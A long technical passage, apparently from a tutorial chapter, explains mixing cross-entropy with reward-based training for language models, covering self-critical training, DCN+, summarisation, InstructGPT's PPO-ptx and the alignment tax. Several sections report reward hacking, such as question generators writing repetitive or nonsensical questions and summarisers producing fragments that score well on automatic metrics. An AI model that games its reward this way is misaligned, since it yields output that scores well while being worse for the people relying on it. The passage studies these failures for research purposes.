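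These checks use answers written for the purpose, but reinforcement learning will produce different ones. Best-of-$n$ sampling previews the effect of this training with little compute. The tester draws 16 or 64 answers per question from the supervised model, keeps the one with the highest reward score, and measures how its length, hedging and agreement with the user differ from the average of the rest. People then compare the selected answers with ordinary ones. For WebGPT, a second reward model trained on separate data predicted the results of such comparisons well for $n$ up to 64, so a model like this can replace some of the human ratings. If people do not prefer the selected answers, the reward model needs better labels before it is used for reinforcement learning.

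## Adding a reward to cross-entropy on reference answers

The oldest form of the combined loss computes both terms on the same questions, each of which comes with a reference answer. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, wrote the sum as

$$L = \gamma\, L_{RL} + (1-\gamma)\, L_{CE},$$

with γ between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1 − γ gives the combined loss in its general form, with λ = γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 the two terms have equal weight, and at γ = 0.9 the reward term counts nine times as much.

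The rewards in this early work were automatic scores, not human feedback. In most projects, a program scored the model's output by comparing it with the reference, usually by measuring the words they shared. People wrote the references, and in some projects they also judged the finished systems.

### Three passes for each question

For each question, a training step runs the model three times. One pass, on the reference answer, supplies the cross-entropy term. In another, the model samples an answer $y^s$. In the remaining pass it writes a greedy answer $\hat{y}$ by taking the most probable token every time. The program scores the sampled and the greedy answers, and the reward term is

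$$L_{RL} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x).$$

When the sampled answer scores higher than the greedy one, the bracket is negative, so lowering the loss makes the sampled answer more likely. If the two have the same score, the reward term contributes nothing to that step.

This is the policy gradient with the greedy answer's reward as the baseline, which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) introduced as self-critical training in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. Some earlier methods trained a second network to predict the baseline, whereas the greedy answer needs only one extra forward pass. It is also the answer that a system with greedy decoding would give its users, so a sampled answer gets a positive update only if its reward is higher than that of the system's current output. Rennie and colleagues trained with cross-entropy first and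 then switched to the reward, while Paulus and colleagues combined both in one loss.

In the toy case, the greedy answer is A, "The Moon", so the baseline is its reward, 0.2. A sample of B gets 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, a sample of C gets −0.2, and a sample of A, which the model draws half the time, gets zero. The average gradient on the logits doesn't change, as with any baseline. The variance of the single-sample gradient on B's logit is 0.062, about half of what it is without a baseline but more than twice what it is with the average reward as the baseline.

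Later work also moved away from the greedy baseline. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, reported that a different baseline gave better results without extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) uses the mean reward of several candidate captions as its baseline. With the greedy baseline, the reward signal is also zero more often as the model grows more confident, because its samples match the greedy answer more often. The cross-entropy term still acts at every step.

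Paulus et al. and Rennie et al. both give a reason for the reward term beyond the choice of metric. During cross-entropy training, the model always continues from the correct preceding words of the reference. In use, it continues from its own words, so after an early mistake it is writing from a beginning unlike any in its training, and errors accumulate. This mismatch is called exposure bias. The reward term trains the model on beginnings it wrote itself, so its training at least includes the situations its mistakes create.

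The design carries over to human feedback because the update uses the reward only as a number. The score doesn't have to be differentiable, and it doesn't matter how it was computed, so a reward model's score for the question and answer can replace the overlap score without any other change to the formula. Subtracting the greedy answer's score also cancels the arbitrary offset in a reward model's scores for each question. Scoring takes more computation, since the reward model has to read both answers.

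Replacing the overlap score with a human reward can put the two terms in conflict. With an overlap score, the reference answer gets the highest possible reward, so both terms have the same best answer and differ only in how they treat other answers. A human reward can favor an answer other than the reference, as it does on "The Moon". The same conflict can occur in real systems, since WebGPT's best answers were preferred to its demonstrators' in more than half of comparisons.

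### DCN+, an overlap reward for span picking

The clearest use of this form for question answering is DCN+, a span-picking system for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Its cross-entropy loss compares positions in the passage, while the two evaluation metrics compare text. Exact match gives 1 for identical text and 0 otherwise. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). If the same words occur twice in a passage and the system picks the occurrence not marked as the reference, both metrics count the answer as correct, but the loss penalises it as heavily as a wrong span. Xiong and colleagues used F1 as the reward, with the greedy span as the baseline.

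In their example of what the reward adds, the reference answer is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017". The usual SQuAD scoring ignores capitals and drops the article, which leaves six words.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Golden State Warriors" | 1 | 3/6 | 0.67 |
| "Warriors" | 1 | 1/6 | 0.29 |
| "history" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the greedy answer is "Warriors" and the sampled answer is "Golden State Warriors", the signal is 0.67 − 0.29 = +0.38, so the reward term makes the longer span more likely. If the sampled answer were "history", the signal would be −0.29.

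The cross-entropy term pushes the model towards the reference answer's boundaries, with the start at "the" and the end at "2017". Suppose the model gives the start position "Golden" a probability of 0.2. In a step of size 1, the cross-entropy term lowers that position's logit by 0.2 and the reward term raises it by 0.38 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.30. With equal weights on the two terms, the logit rises by 0.10.

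However, F1 introduces its own distortion. If the greedy answer is "Golden State Warriors" and the sample is "Warriors", the signal is −0.38, although "Warriors" is a correct answer. The reward measures closeness to the reference's wording, which would not matter to a reader who wanted only the name.

DCN+ estimates the start and end of the answer in several rounds, each building on the previous estimate. The cross-entropy loss is summed over all the rounds, while the reward depends only on the final span. Xiong and colleagues trained with both terms from the beginning and had the model learn their weights. They argued that a model already trained heavily with cross-entropy explores too little once the reward is added, so they treated the terms as two tasks to learn together.

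On the SQuAD development set, the full system scored 74.5% exact match and 83.1% F1. When Xiong and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy alone, the scores fell to 73.8% and 82.1%. Removing their new encoder, the part of the network that reads the passage and question, lowered the scores more, by 1.4 points of exact match and 1.6 of F1. The reward's contribution is modest, and part of it is a gain in F1, which was itself the reward, although exact match also rose. The published comparison gives one result for each configuration, so it does not show how much scores vary between training runs.

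Xiong and colleagues report that when they trained on the reward without cross-entropy, it was "extremely difficult to learn the policy", which they attribute to the size of the space of possible answers. This may be because an untrained model draws almost at random from tens of thousands of spans, most of which share no words with the reference. When both the sampled and the greedy span score 0, the self-critical signal is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Cross-entropy gives the model a training signal on every question, which soon moves its samples toward spans that earn different rewards. The system trained on both at first did worse than the one trained on cross-entropy alone, because it was learning to use the reward from scratch, but it later did better.

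The ablation does not include staged training, with cross-entropy first and the reward second, so it does not test the claim that joint training is better. It also cannot show a loss of fluency, because DCN+ copies its answers from the passage and a badly chosen reward can only make those answers start or end in odd places. In systems that write their own text, such a reward could also reduce fluency.

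### Readers' judgements of mixed training

Paulus and colleagues tested the mixed loss on summaries of news articles. They first trained a model with cross-entropy, then continued training it in two ways, with the reward alone and with the mixed loss. They chose ROUGE-L as the reward after trying ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs and led to summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

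They kept cross-entropy because it trains the model as a language model conditioned on the article. Such a model captures readability better than word overlap does, so they expected the term to keep the summaries natural. To test this, they had five people rate each summary from 1 to 10 for 100 articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. The raters did not know which system had written which summary.

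| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only, after cross-entropy | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss, after cross-entropy | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the best overlap scores and the worst ratings from people. Its typical fault was a string of short, broken-off sentences near the end of a summary. One summary about the racing driver Jenson Button includes fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps", yet its ROUGE-1 score was 50.0, against 41.6 for the cross-entropy model's summary and 44.0 for the mixed model's. Each fragment contains words that are likely to match the reference, and ROUGE does not measure whether those words form a sentence. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the reward-only scores out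 of its comparisons because of that model's poor readability.

Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.9984, which makes λ equal to 624. Cross-entropy matters more than this ratio implies, because γ also compensates for a difference in scale. Before weighting, the multiplier on the reference answer is always 1, while the multiplier on the sampled answer is a difference between two ROUGE scores. If that difference is 0.02, the weighted multipliers are about 0.020 for the sample and 0.0016 for the reference. The reward's pushes also change sign from sample to sample and partly cancel, whereas those of cross-entropy always favour the reference. Adding cross-entropy at this weight, with no other change, raised readability from 4.18 to 7.04.

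The mixed model's lead over plain cross-entropy is much smaller, about 0.3 points on each scale, and with 100 articles and no reported margin of error it could be due to chance. The paper's abstract also presents the results flatteringly by quoting the reward-only model's ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 next to human ratings that favour the mixed model. The mixed model can also write fluent sentences that are false. Its summary of the Button article consists of complete sentences, but one says Button was a team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", where the article describes 11 races since two other drivers collided in Belgium.

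Google's translation team had already found that scores were only weakly linked to human judgement. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model trained with cross-entropy until it stopped improving, then refined with a mixed objective. The reward had a weight of 1 and the log-likelihood 0.017, so λ is about 59. The reward was GLEU, a sentence-level overlap score that counts matching sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. The baseline was the mean score of 15 sampled translations.

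On English to French, the refinement raised the average score of eight models on BLEU, the standard overlap measure for translation, from 38.95 to 39.92. On English to German it did not help (24.67 before, 24.60 after), although the score on the development set rose by about 0.4. The developers also combined eight models into one English-to-French system and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6. With the refinement, the combined system's BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations received 4.82.

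The paper lists possible reasons, including a small sample, a gain in BLEU too small for people to notice, and a mismatch between BLEU and real quality. The developers left the refinement out of their experiments on production data, where it would have added days of training for a doubtful gain. Together with the summarisation ratings, these results are good evidence that cross-entropy keeps an automatic reward from making text worse, but much weaker evidence that readers find the text better with such a reward.

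### Question generators that exploited their rewards

Work on question generation shows that keeping the cross-entropy term does not always prevent the text from getting worse. In this task, the model receives a passage, often with an answer marked in it, and writes a question. Developers use the output to build datasets for question answering and to test readers. Early systems also combined cross-entropy with a reward. *Putting the Horse Before the Cart* (2018), for example, adds a weighted reward to the supervised loss, based on overlap scores or on measures designed for questions.

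Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, checked such rewards against human opinion. They trained a question generator on SQuAD with cross-entropy, then fine-tuned it with several rewards while keeping the cross-entropy term. One reward was the question's probability under a separate language model, a proxy for fluency. Another was the F1 score of a question answering system answering the question from the passage. They also trained a discriminator to distinguish generated questions from human ones, and rewarded questions that it classified as human.

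The reward scores mostly rose, as intended. Three workers rated 300 questions from 1 to 5. The generator without fine-tuning received 3.34 for fluency and 3.12 for relevance. After fine-tuning with the language model and question answering rewards, its ratings fell to 3.05 and 2.75. With the discriminator added, they were 2.89 and 2.82. Human-written questions received 4.67 and 4.72.

The outputs show where the scores went wrong. For a passage about the founders of the United Methodist Church, the human-written question was "who were two of the founders of the united methodist church?" The generator with the language model reward kept repeating the phrase "according to the writings of the church 's founders", because repetition is easy to predict and so gets a high probability. The generator with the question answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?" This makes no sense to a person, but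 it contains a word next to the answer in the passage, which was enough for the question answering system to find the right place.

Hosking and Riedel also measured the correlation between the scores and the human ratings. It was 0.44 between the question answering score and relevance, and 0.36 between the language model score and fluency. The scores were good at identifying the worst questions but did not separate mediocre ones from good ones. They may be adequate for filtering finished outputs, as Hosking and Riedel suggest, but they are a poor basis for training, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores highest.

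Cross-entropy protected the summaries but not the questions. The weight given to it may be part of the reason, but Hosking and Riedel do not state theirs. The rewards also differ. ROUGE compares the output with the reference, so an output that scores well resembles the text that cross-entropy trains the model to produce. The language model and question answering scores do not use the reference, so optimizing them can move the model far from it, and a weak cross-entropy term may not bring it back.

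Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, found that the choice of reward matters. They trained a model to generate questions that require several facts to answer, and added three weighted rewards to its cross-entropy loss. A language model scored fluency, a question answering model scored whether the passage answers the question, and a classifier scored relevance. They trained the classifier on human-written questions and corrupted copies, some of which had a name swapped for another from the same passage.

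With all three rewards, BLEU-4 rose from 13.46 to 15.41, but METEOR, another overlap score, fell from 21.39 to 19.61. Some of the BLEU gain may reflect length, since the original generator's questions were 1.44 times as long as the human ones and the reward-trained generator's were only 1.13 times as long. Human judges found that the relevance reward improved the questions substantially but the answerability reward made them worse. Xie and colleagues attribute the worsening to bias in the question answering model. They conclude that a reward is more likely to improve quality if its scores correlate well with human judgements.

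In *Ask to Learn*, Scialom and Staiano (2019) tried to design a reward that prevents this exploit. They wanted questions that the surrounding paragraph answers but the source sentence does not. Their reward was a question answering model's confidence on the paragraph minus its confidence on the sentence, so a question that inflates both equally gains nothing. They used the γ-weighted loss with a greedy baseline. Three professional English speakers rated 50 examples from 1 to 5. Relevance rose from 2.54 to 2.65 and soundness fell from 3.21 to 3.09, changes too small to mean much with so few examples. Training took about 12 hours with the reward and 45 minutes without it.

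### Learned human rewards and present uses

In each of these failures, the score was chosen because good text tends to score well, but training found text that scored well without being good. Cross-entropy can limit how far the model drifts towards such text, but it does not correct the score. The remedy is to fit the reward to people's judgements of the model's own answers, as WebGPT, GopherCite and InstructGPT did. Learning a reward is not enough by itself. Hosking and Riedel's discriminator was also a learned reward, but it learned to separate human questions from generated ones rather than good questions from bad ones. Fitting a reward model to preferences addresses that problem, though over-optimisation remains a risk.

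For question answering, the γ-weighted loss suits tasks in which every question has a reference and a program can score the output. Researchers have used it to pick spans, write questions and summarise forum answers. In *AnswerSumm*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) had ten professional linguists summarise 4,631 question threads, then trained BART, a pretrained text-to-text model, on the summaries. Their mixed loss gave the reward term a weight of 0.9 and cross-entropy a weight of 0.1. One reward measured how well the forum answers support each sentence of the summary, and the other measured the range of meanings the summary covers. Training alternated between the two rewards from batch to batch.

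Like Xiong and colleagues, they got better results when they introduced the reward early. A model already fine-tuned on answer summaries responded less well to the rewards than one trained from plain BART with both cross-entropy and the rewards. The gains were still small. Compared with the same model without rewards, the coverage score rose from 0.01 to 0.05, but the support score fell from 0.77 to 0.76 and ROUGE-1 fell from 29.10 to 28.81.

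The linguists' summaries scored only 0.46 on support and 0.03 on coverage, below the reward-trained model on both. Once a model scores above the linguists, a higher reward no longer means a summary closer to what an expert would write. Copying is the safest way to get a high support score, and only 3.9% of the words in the reward-trained model's summaries were new, compared with 21% in the linguists'. Fabbri and colleagues examined 25 outputs and found them largely consistent with the forum answers and very close to their wording.

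A developer with a reward model and a set of reference answers can use the same loss for long answers to open questions. The reward model scores the sampled and greedy answers, and the cross-entropy term uses the references. Before training, it is worth having the reward model or a few judges compare the references with the starting model's own answers. Where the references are rated worse, the cross-entropy term will train the model towards answers that people like less, and improving the references is likely to help more than changing γ.

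## Adding cross-entropy on ordinary text to reinforcement learning from human feedback

When the cross-entropy term uses reference answers, it can push the model toward a different answer than the reward does. Ouyang and colleagues mostly avoided this conflict in InstructGPT by computing the term on text drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. Most of this text is unrelated to users' questions. They included it to keep the model from losing abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

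The method is called PPO-ptx, where "ptx" refers to the pretraining mix. PPO is proximal policy optimization, a policy gradient algorithm that limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With the paper's settings, the update stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved about 20% in the favoured direction.

### The PPO-ptx objective

In the notation used so far, with $z$ for a piece of pretraining text, training maximises

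$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}_{pre}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

Ouyang and colleagues computed the reward $r$ with a 6-billion-parameter reward model for answering models of every size (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). The second part is the KL penalty, with β = 0.02. If training has made an answer 100 times more probable than it was under the reference model, the penalty lowers its reward by 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09. The last part is the cross-entropy term with its sign reversed, so maximising it keeps the pretraining text probable. Its coefficient γ is 27.8, which corresponds to λ of about 0.036 in the general form, but the two gradients differ so much in scale that one can infer little from this value about which term has more influence.

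Before reinforcement learning, the starting model had two passes of supervised fine-tuning on the labelers' demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 sampled answers to about 31,000 prompts, roughly eight per prompt.

Each batch held 512 answers, split into minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, the training code computed the PPO gradient, then γ times the gradient on pretraining text, and added both into the same buffers before updating the weights. The run used eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer, about two million in total.

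Ouyang and colleagues chose eight pretraining examples per answer as a compromise. This ratio affects how noisy the pretraining gradient is, while γ sets its strength. With four examples per answer, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, which the pretraining term is meant to prevent. With 32, preliminary human ratings were better, but training took several times as long. With eight, training took twice as long as with plain PPO. The whole PPO-ptx run for the largest model still took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

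### Why the KL penalty does not cover ordinary text

Both the KL penalty and the pretraining term keep the model close to its earlier state, but they apply to different inputs. The KL penalty depends only on the model's answers to training prompts. In the data for InstructGPT's reward model, questions about a supplied text made up 2.6% of the prompts, translation had no category of its own, and more than 96% of the text was English. A model could therefore become much worse at reading comprehension or at translating French while the penalty barely changed.

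Training a language model on one kind of prompt can change its behaviour on another because all inputs pass through the same weights. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyses how this happens. Just before predicting a token, the model turns the preceding text into a list of numbers called a feature vector. These vectors point in similar directions even across unrelated samples, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another (1 would mean the same direction). Tomihari splits each update into two parts, one of which depends on these similarities. If none of the similarities is negative, this part of a rewarded update gives its largest boost to the sampled token in every context, not only the one where the model sampled it. The other part is more sensitive to context.

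A toy model with two weights, $w$ and $u$, shows why a stronger KL penalty can't easily solve the problem. The model gives a long answer to an ordinary request with probability $\sigma(w)$, and to a reading-test question with probability $\sigma(w + u - 2)$. Both weights start at 0, so the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.12. Reinforcement learning uses only ordinary requests, for which people prefer long answers, so it raises $w$ to 2 and leaves $u$ at 0. The model now gives long answers to 88% of ordinary requests, but also to 50% of reading questions, although it was never rewarded for doing so.

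The KL divergence on the requests is 0.33. Its gradient with respect to $u$ is zero, because $u$ has no effect on requests. A larger β can correct the reading answers only by moving $w$ back towards 0, which lowers the reward. If we add pretraining text in which 12% of reading questions get long answers, the likelihood of that text is highest when $w + u = 0$, so training can lower $u$ to −2 without changing $w$. The model then gives long answers to 88% of requests and 12% of reading questions. Real networks don't have a separate weight for every skill, so some conflict between the pretraining text and the reward remains.

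### Scores recovered on public tests

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on standard datasets, several of them for question answering. SQuADv2 extends SQuAD with questions that the passage does not answer. DROP's questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. In HellaSwag, the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, using F1 for SQuADv2 and DROP, accuracy for HellaSwag and BLEU for translation. "Few-shot" prompts included worked examples of the task, and "zero-shot" prompts did not.

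| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | PPO, few-shot | PPO-ptx, few-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | PPO, zero-shot | PPO-ptx, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Plain PPO, even with its KL penalty, did worse than GPT-3 on all four tests. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax, because training a model to produce preferred answers makes it worse at other tasks. The loss is a particular problem for question answering systems. Plain PPO lost about 18 points of few-shot F1 on SQuADv2, which tests answering from a passage, the skill that retrieval-augmented generation relies on.

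The pretraining term reduced the loss in score on every test in the table and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level. Ouyang and colleagues say that performance still lags GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. Their scores show that this is too harsh for few-shot SQuADv2, where the largest PPO-ptx model matches GPT-3, but the zero-shot results are less encouraging than they suggest. On zero-shot DROP, the term recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost. In the 6-billion-parameter model, zero-shot scores were lower with the term than under plain PPO, at 10.6 against 12.3 on DROP and 47.2 against 47.4 on SQuADv2.

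A change in answer format may explain part of the decline in zero-shot scores. The supervised baseline, trained without reinforcement learning, scored only 15.8 on zero-shot DROP, but with examples in the prompt it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3. It could evidently still do the task when shown the expected form of answer. F1 also penalises extra words, so a model that has learned to answer in full sentences loses points even when it is right. Answer format can't explain the whole decline in performance, since plain PPO also lost 7.5 points on few-shot DROP.

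Labelers liked PPO and PPO-ptx, the version with the added cross-entropy term, about equally. On prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, however, PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When a task required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A model can therefore score lower on DROP and still use a source more faithfully, so developers need to measure both.

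The exception is TruthfulQA, where the smallest PPO-ptx model (1.3 billion parameters) did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Its answers were true 29.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for GPT-3 and 54.6% for plain PPO, according to classifiers trained for the purpose. The pretraining term therefore cancelled the whole gain from human feedback on this measure. At 175 billion parameters, the term lowered the score much less, from 75.5% to 71.2%, while GPT-3 scored 28.4%. When answers also had to be informative, the small PPO-ptx model scored 28.5%, above GPT-3's 19.3% but still far below plain PPO's 52.4%.

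A likely reason is that web text repeats the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for, so training on more of it makes them more probable again. The cross-entropy term preserves unwanted as well as useful behavior. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences about different social groups, plain PPO favored one sentence of a pair more strongly than GPT-3 did, while PPO-ptx was almost exactly level with GPT-3.

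### Raising the KL penalty instead

Ouyang and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of dropping the pretraining term and increasing β. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model for the penalty. They raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times its usual value, but the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply. With the pretraining term, any γ of 20 or more recovered the scores on the same model with a small drop in reward. Human ratings hardly changed across the values of γ they tested.

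The failure of the larger penalty matches the two-weight example, but Ouyang and colleagues ran the KL sweep only on their smallest model. They also used DROP and SQuADv2 when choosing γ, so the recovery on those two datasets is partly a result of that tuning. HellaSwag and translation are fairer tests of whether the method protects abilities that γ was not tuned to preserve.

The KL penalty is still needed when the objective includes the pretraining term. With that term, human ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2. Without the penalty, the objective does not limit how far the answers drift, so the model can exploit errors in the reward model while still predicting web text well.

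The cross-entropy term also doesn't prevent forgetting permanently. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model with it for 512,000 sampled answers instead of 256,000, using three random seeds, the model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The term made training more stable. For the two smaller models, plain PPO diverged at every learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, while PPO-ptx, which includes the term, was less sensitive to the learning rate.

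### Later tests of the alignment tax

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared a wider range of remedies. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model with public pretraining data, on conversations and then trained it against a reward model. Their main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picks the best answer to each prompt, and the model trains on the chosen answers with cross-entropy before the next round. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

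They then added pretraining text in the same way as PPO-ptx, except that they set the weight through the amount of text, from a quarter of the volume of the reward-selected answers up to four times that volume. The alternative they favoured was model averaging, which takes the weights from before and after reward training and interpolates between them:

$$\theta_{avg} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{before} + \alpha\,\theta_{after}.$$

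Averaging needs no pretraining data or further training, and a developer can try many values of α on a finished model. It gave a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than replaying pretraining text did on common-sense questions and translation, but a worse one on reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text was too small a sample to cover every ability, since it was at most about 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, or roughly 0.1%. For a system that answers from documents, the reading comprehension result matters most, and it favours the pretraining term.

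A separate experiment with PPO tested KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties only partly reduced the forgetting, and averaging did much better. This agrees with the InstructGPT result, but the study doesn't show whether the pretraining term or the KL penalty works better, because it tested them with different algorithms. In the test of pretraining text, the reward was used only to select answers, so both parts of the loss were cross-entropy. The comparisons also relied on a reward model's score to measure what people prefer.

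Lin and colleagues then averaged the lower, middle and upper layers in different proportions. They tested this on Zephyr-7B-β, whose developers had trained it directly on preference pairs, and both measures improved slightly. Its win rate against GPT-4's answers, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9.

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) does the averaging during training. It merges each reward update with the change in weights that supervised fine-tuning had already made, and reports higher reward and less tax than averaging at the end. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the reward itself. In its experiments with PPO, a reward that applied different criteria to different types of question, and included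 relevance to the question, led to less tax on a set of standard language tasks. The two-weight example shows why this might help, since a reward that favours length only where people want it gives the model less reason to write long answers everywhere.

There is little evidence that the pretraining term is a standard part of RLHF, though some accounts treat it as one. Lin and colleagues name one later project that followed InstructGPT in replaying pretraining text, a 2023 study of PPO by Zheng and colleagues. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert lists the term among tools that developers added to stabilise one setup and mostly dropped for simplicity in the next generation of models.

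There are practical obstacles to using the cross-entropy term. It needs the pretraining data, or something close to it, which many developers who start from a published model cannot access. At InstructGPT's ratio, it also doubles the training time. Lin and colleagues observed that nearly all the leading open models of the time used rejection sampling or direct training on preference pairs instead of PPO.

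### Whether reinforcement learning still needs an anchor

If reinforcement learning did little damage to a model's other abilities, neither the pretraining term nor the KL penalty would be worth including. The best evidence that it does little damage comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, using supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. Because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new task and unrelated tests. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

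Forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one on prompts from the new task. In a toy problem with images of digits, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model. For the language models it explained 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise in their estimates. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well.

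They attribute the difference in forgetting to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning trains on answers to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, so each update changes the model only a little. To check this, they sampled answers from the model and trained it on the correct ones with plain cross-entropy. This caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. An offline method that learned from both good and bad examples, all from sources other than the model, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Cross-entropy itself is therefore not the cause. In the digits problem, supervised fine-tuning even beat reinforcement learning when the labels were the correct ones closest to what the model would already have chosen.

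In a combined loss, cross-entropy on reference answers written by people can move the model's outputs far from what it would otherwise write. The model has already learned to predict pretraining text, so cross-entropy on that text should have little effect until the model starts to drift.

It is less clear that the main finding carries over to rewards learned from human judgement. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the fully successful model closest to the starting one. That helps only if many models can be fully successful. In the toy case of the tides, suppose a checker passes A, "The Moon", and B, the fuller explanation, but fails C, "The wind". If the starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the closest fully successful model gives them 0.625, 0.375 and 0, at a KL divergence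 of 0.22 from the start.

With the human rewards of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.0 in the toy case, only the model that always answers B earns the maximum. Its divergence from the start is 1.20, more than five times as large as with the checker. A checker gives no further reward for change once every answer passes, but a reward model scores each answer separately, so a slightly higher score is nearly always possible. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the best model's divergence from the start is only 0.09.

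InstructGPT's plain PPO used a learned reward and trained on the model's own answers with a KL penalty, but its scores still fell on four tests. The rejection sampling used by Lin and colleagues closely resembles the version of reinforcement learning in which Shenfeld and colleagues trained on correct samples alone. Both methods take answers from the current model and apply cross-entropy to the good ones, and both studies used models of about 3 billion parameters. Yet Lin and colleagues' model lost reading and translation ability as its reward rose, while Shenfeld and colleagues' model lost very little. The studies differ in their base models, tasks and tests, so the reward is only one possible explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know whether their results hold for the largest models or for more varied kinds of text.

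The same caution applies to the 2026 recipes without a KL penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty to speed up improvement. Lambert also co-authored TMax, a recipe for models that carry out tasks in a computer's command line. In TMax, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

The main danger for TMax was a different kind of drift, in which the copy of the model that generates the text can get out of step with the copy in training. Its tasks can run to more than 20 turns, and instability grew beyond 10 turns and did not appear below five. Newer methods exclude tokens from the update when the two copies disagree too much on them. A system that answers a question in one turn doesn't have this problem, although one that searches the web over many steps might.

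Lambert also shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about a million sampled answers with a checkable reward and no KL penalty (β = 0). The reward increased, while the drift from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Such a run doesn't measure whether people like the answers. With a learned reward, a small KL penalty is still worth keeping.

Whether to add pretraining text as well depends on what the system has to do besides give answers that its judges rate highly. A developer can check whether it is needed by running a reading comprehension test on the model before and after reinforcement learning, with and without examples in the prompt. If the score falls only without examples, the model has probably changed its default format, and a clearer prompt may be enough. If the score falls in both cases, the model has lost some of its reading ability, and pretraining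 text or model averaging is worth the extra work.

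## Adding cross-entropy to losses computed on ranked answers

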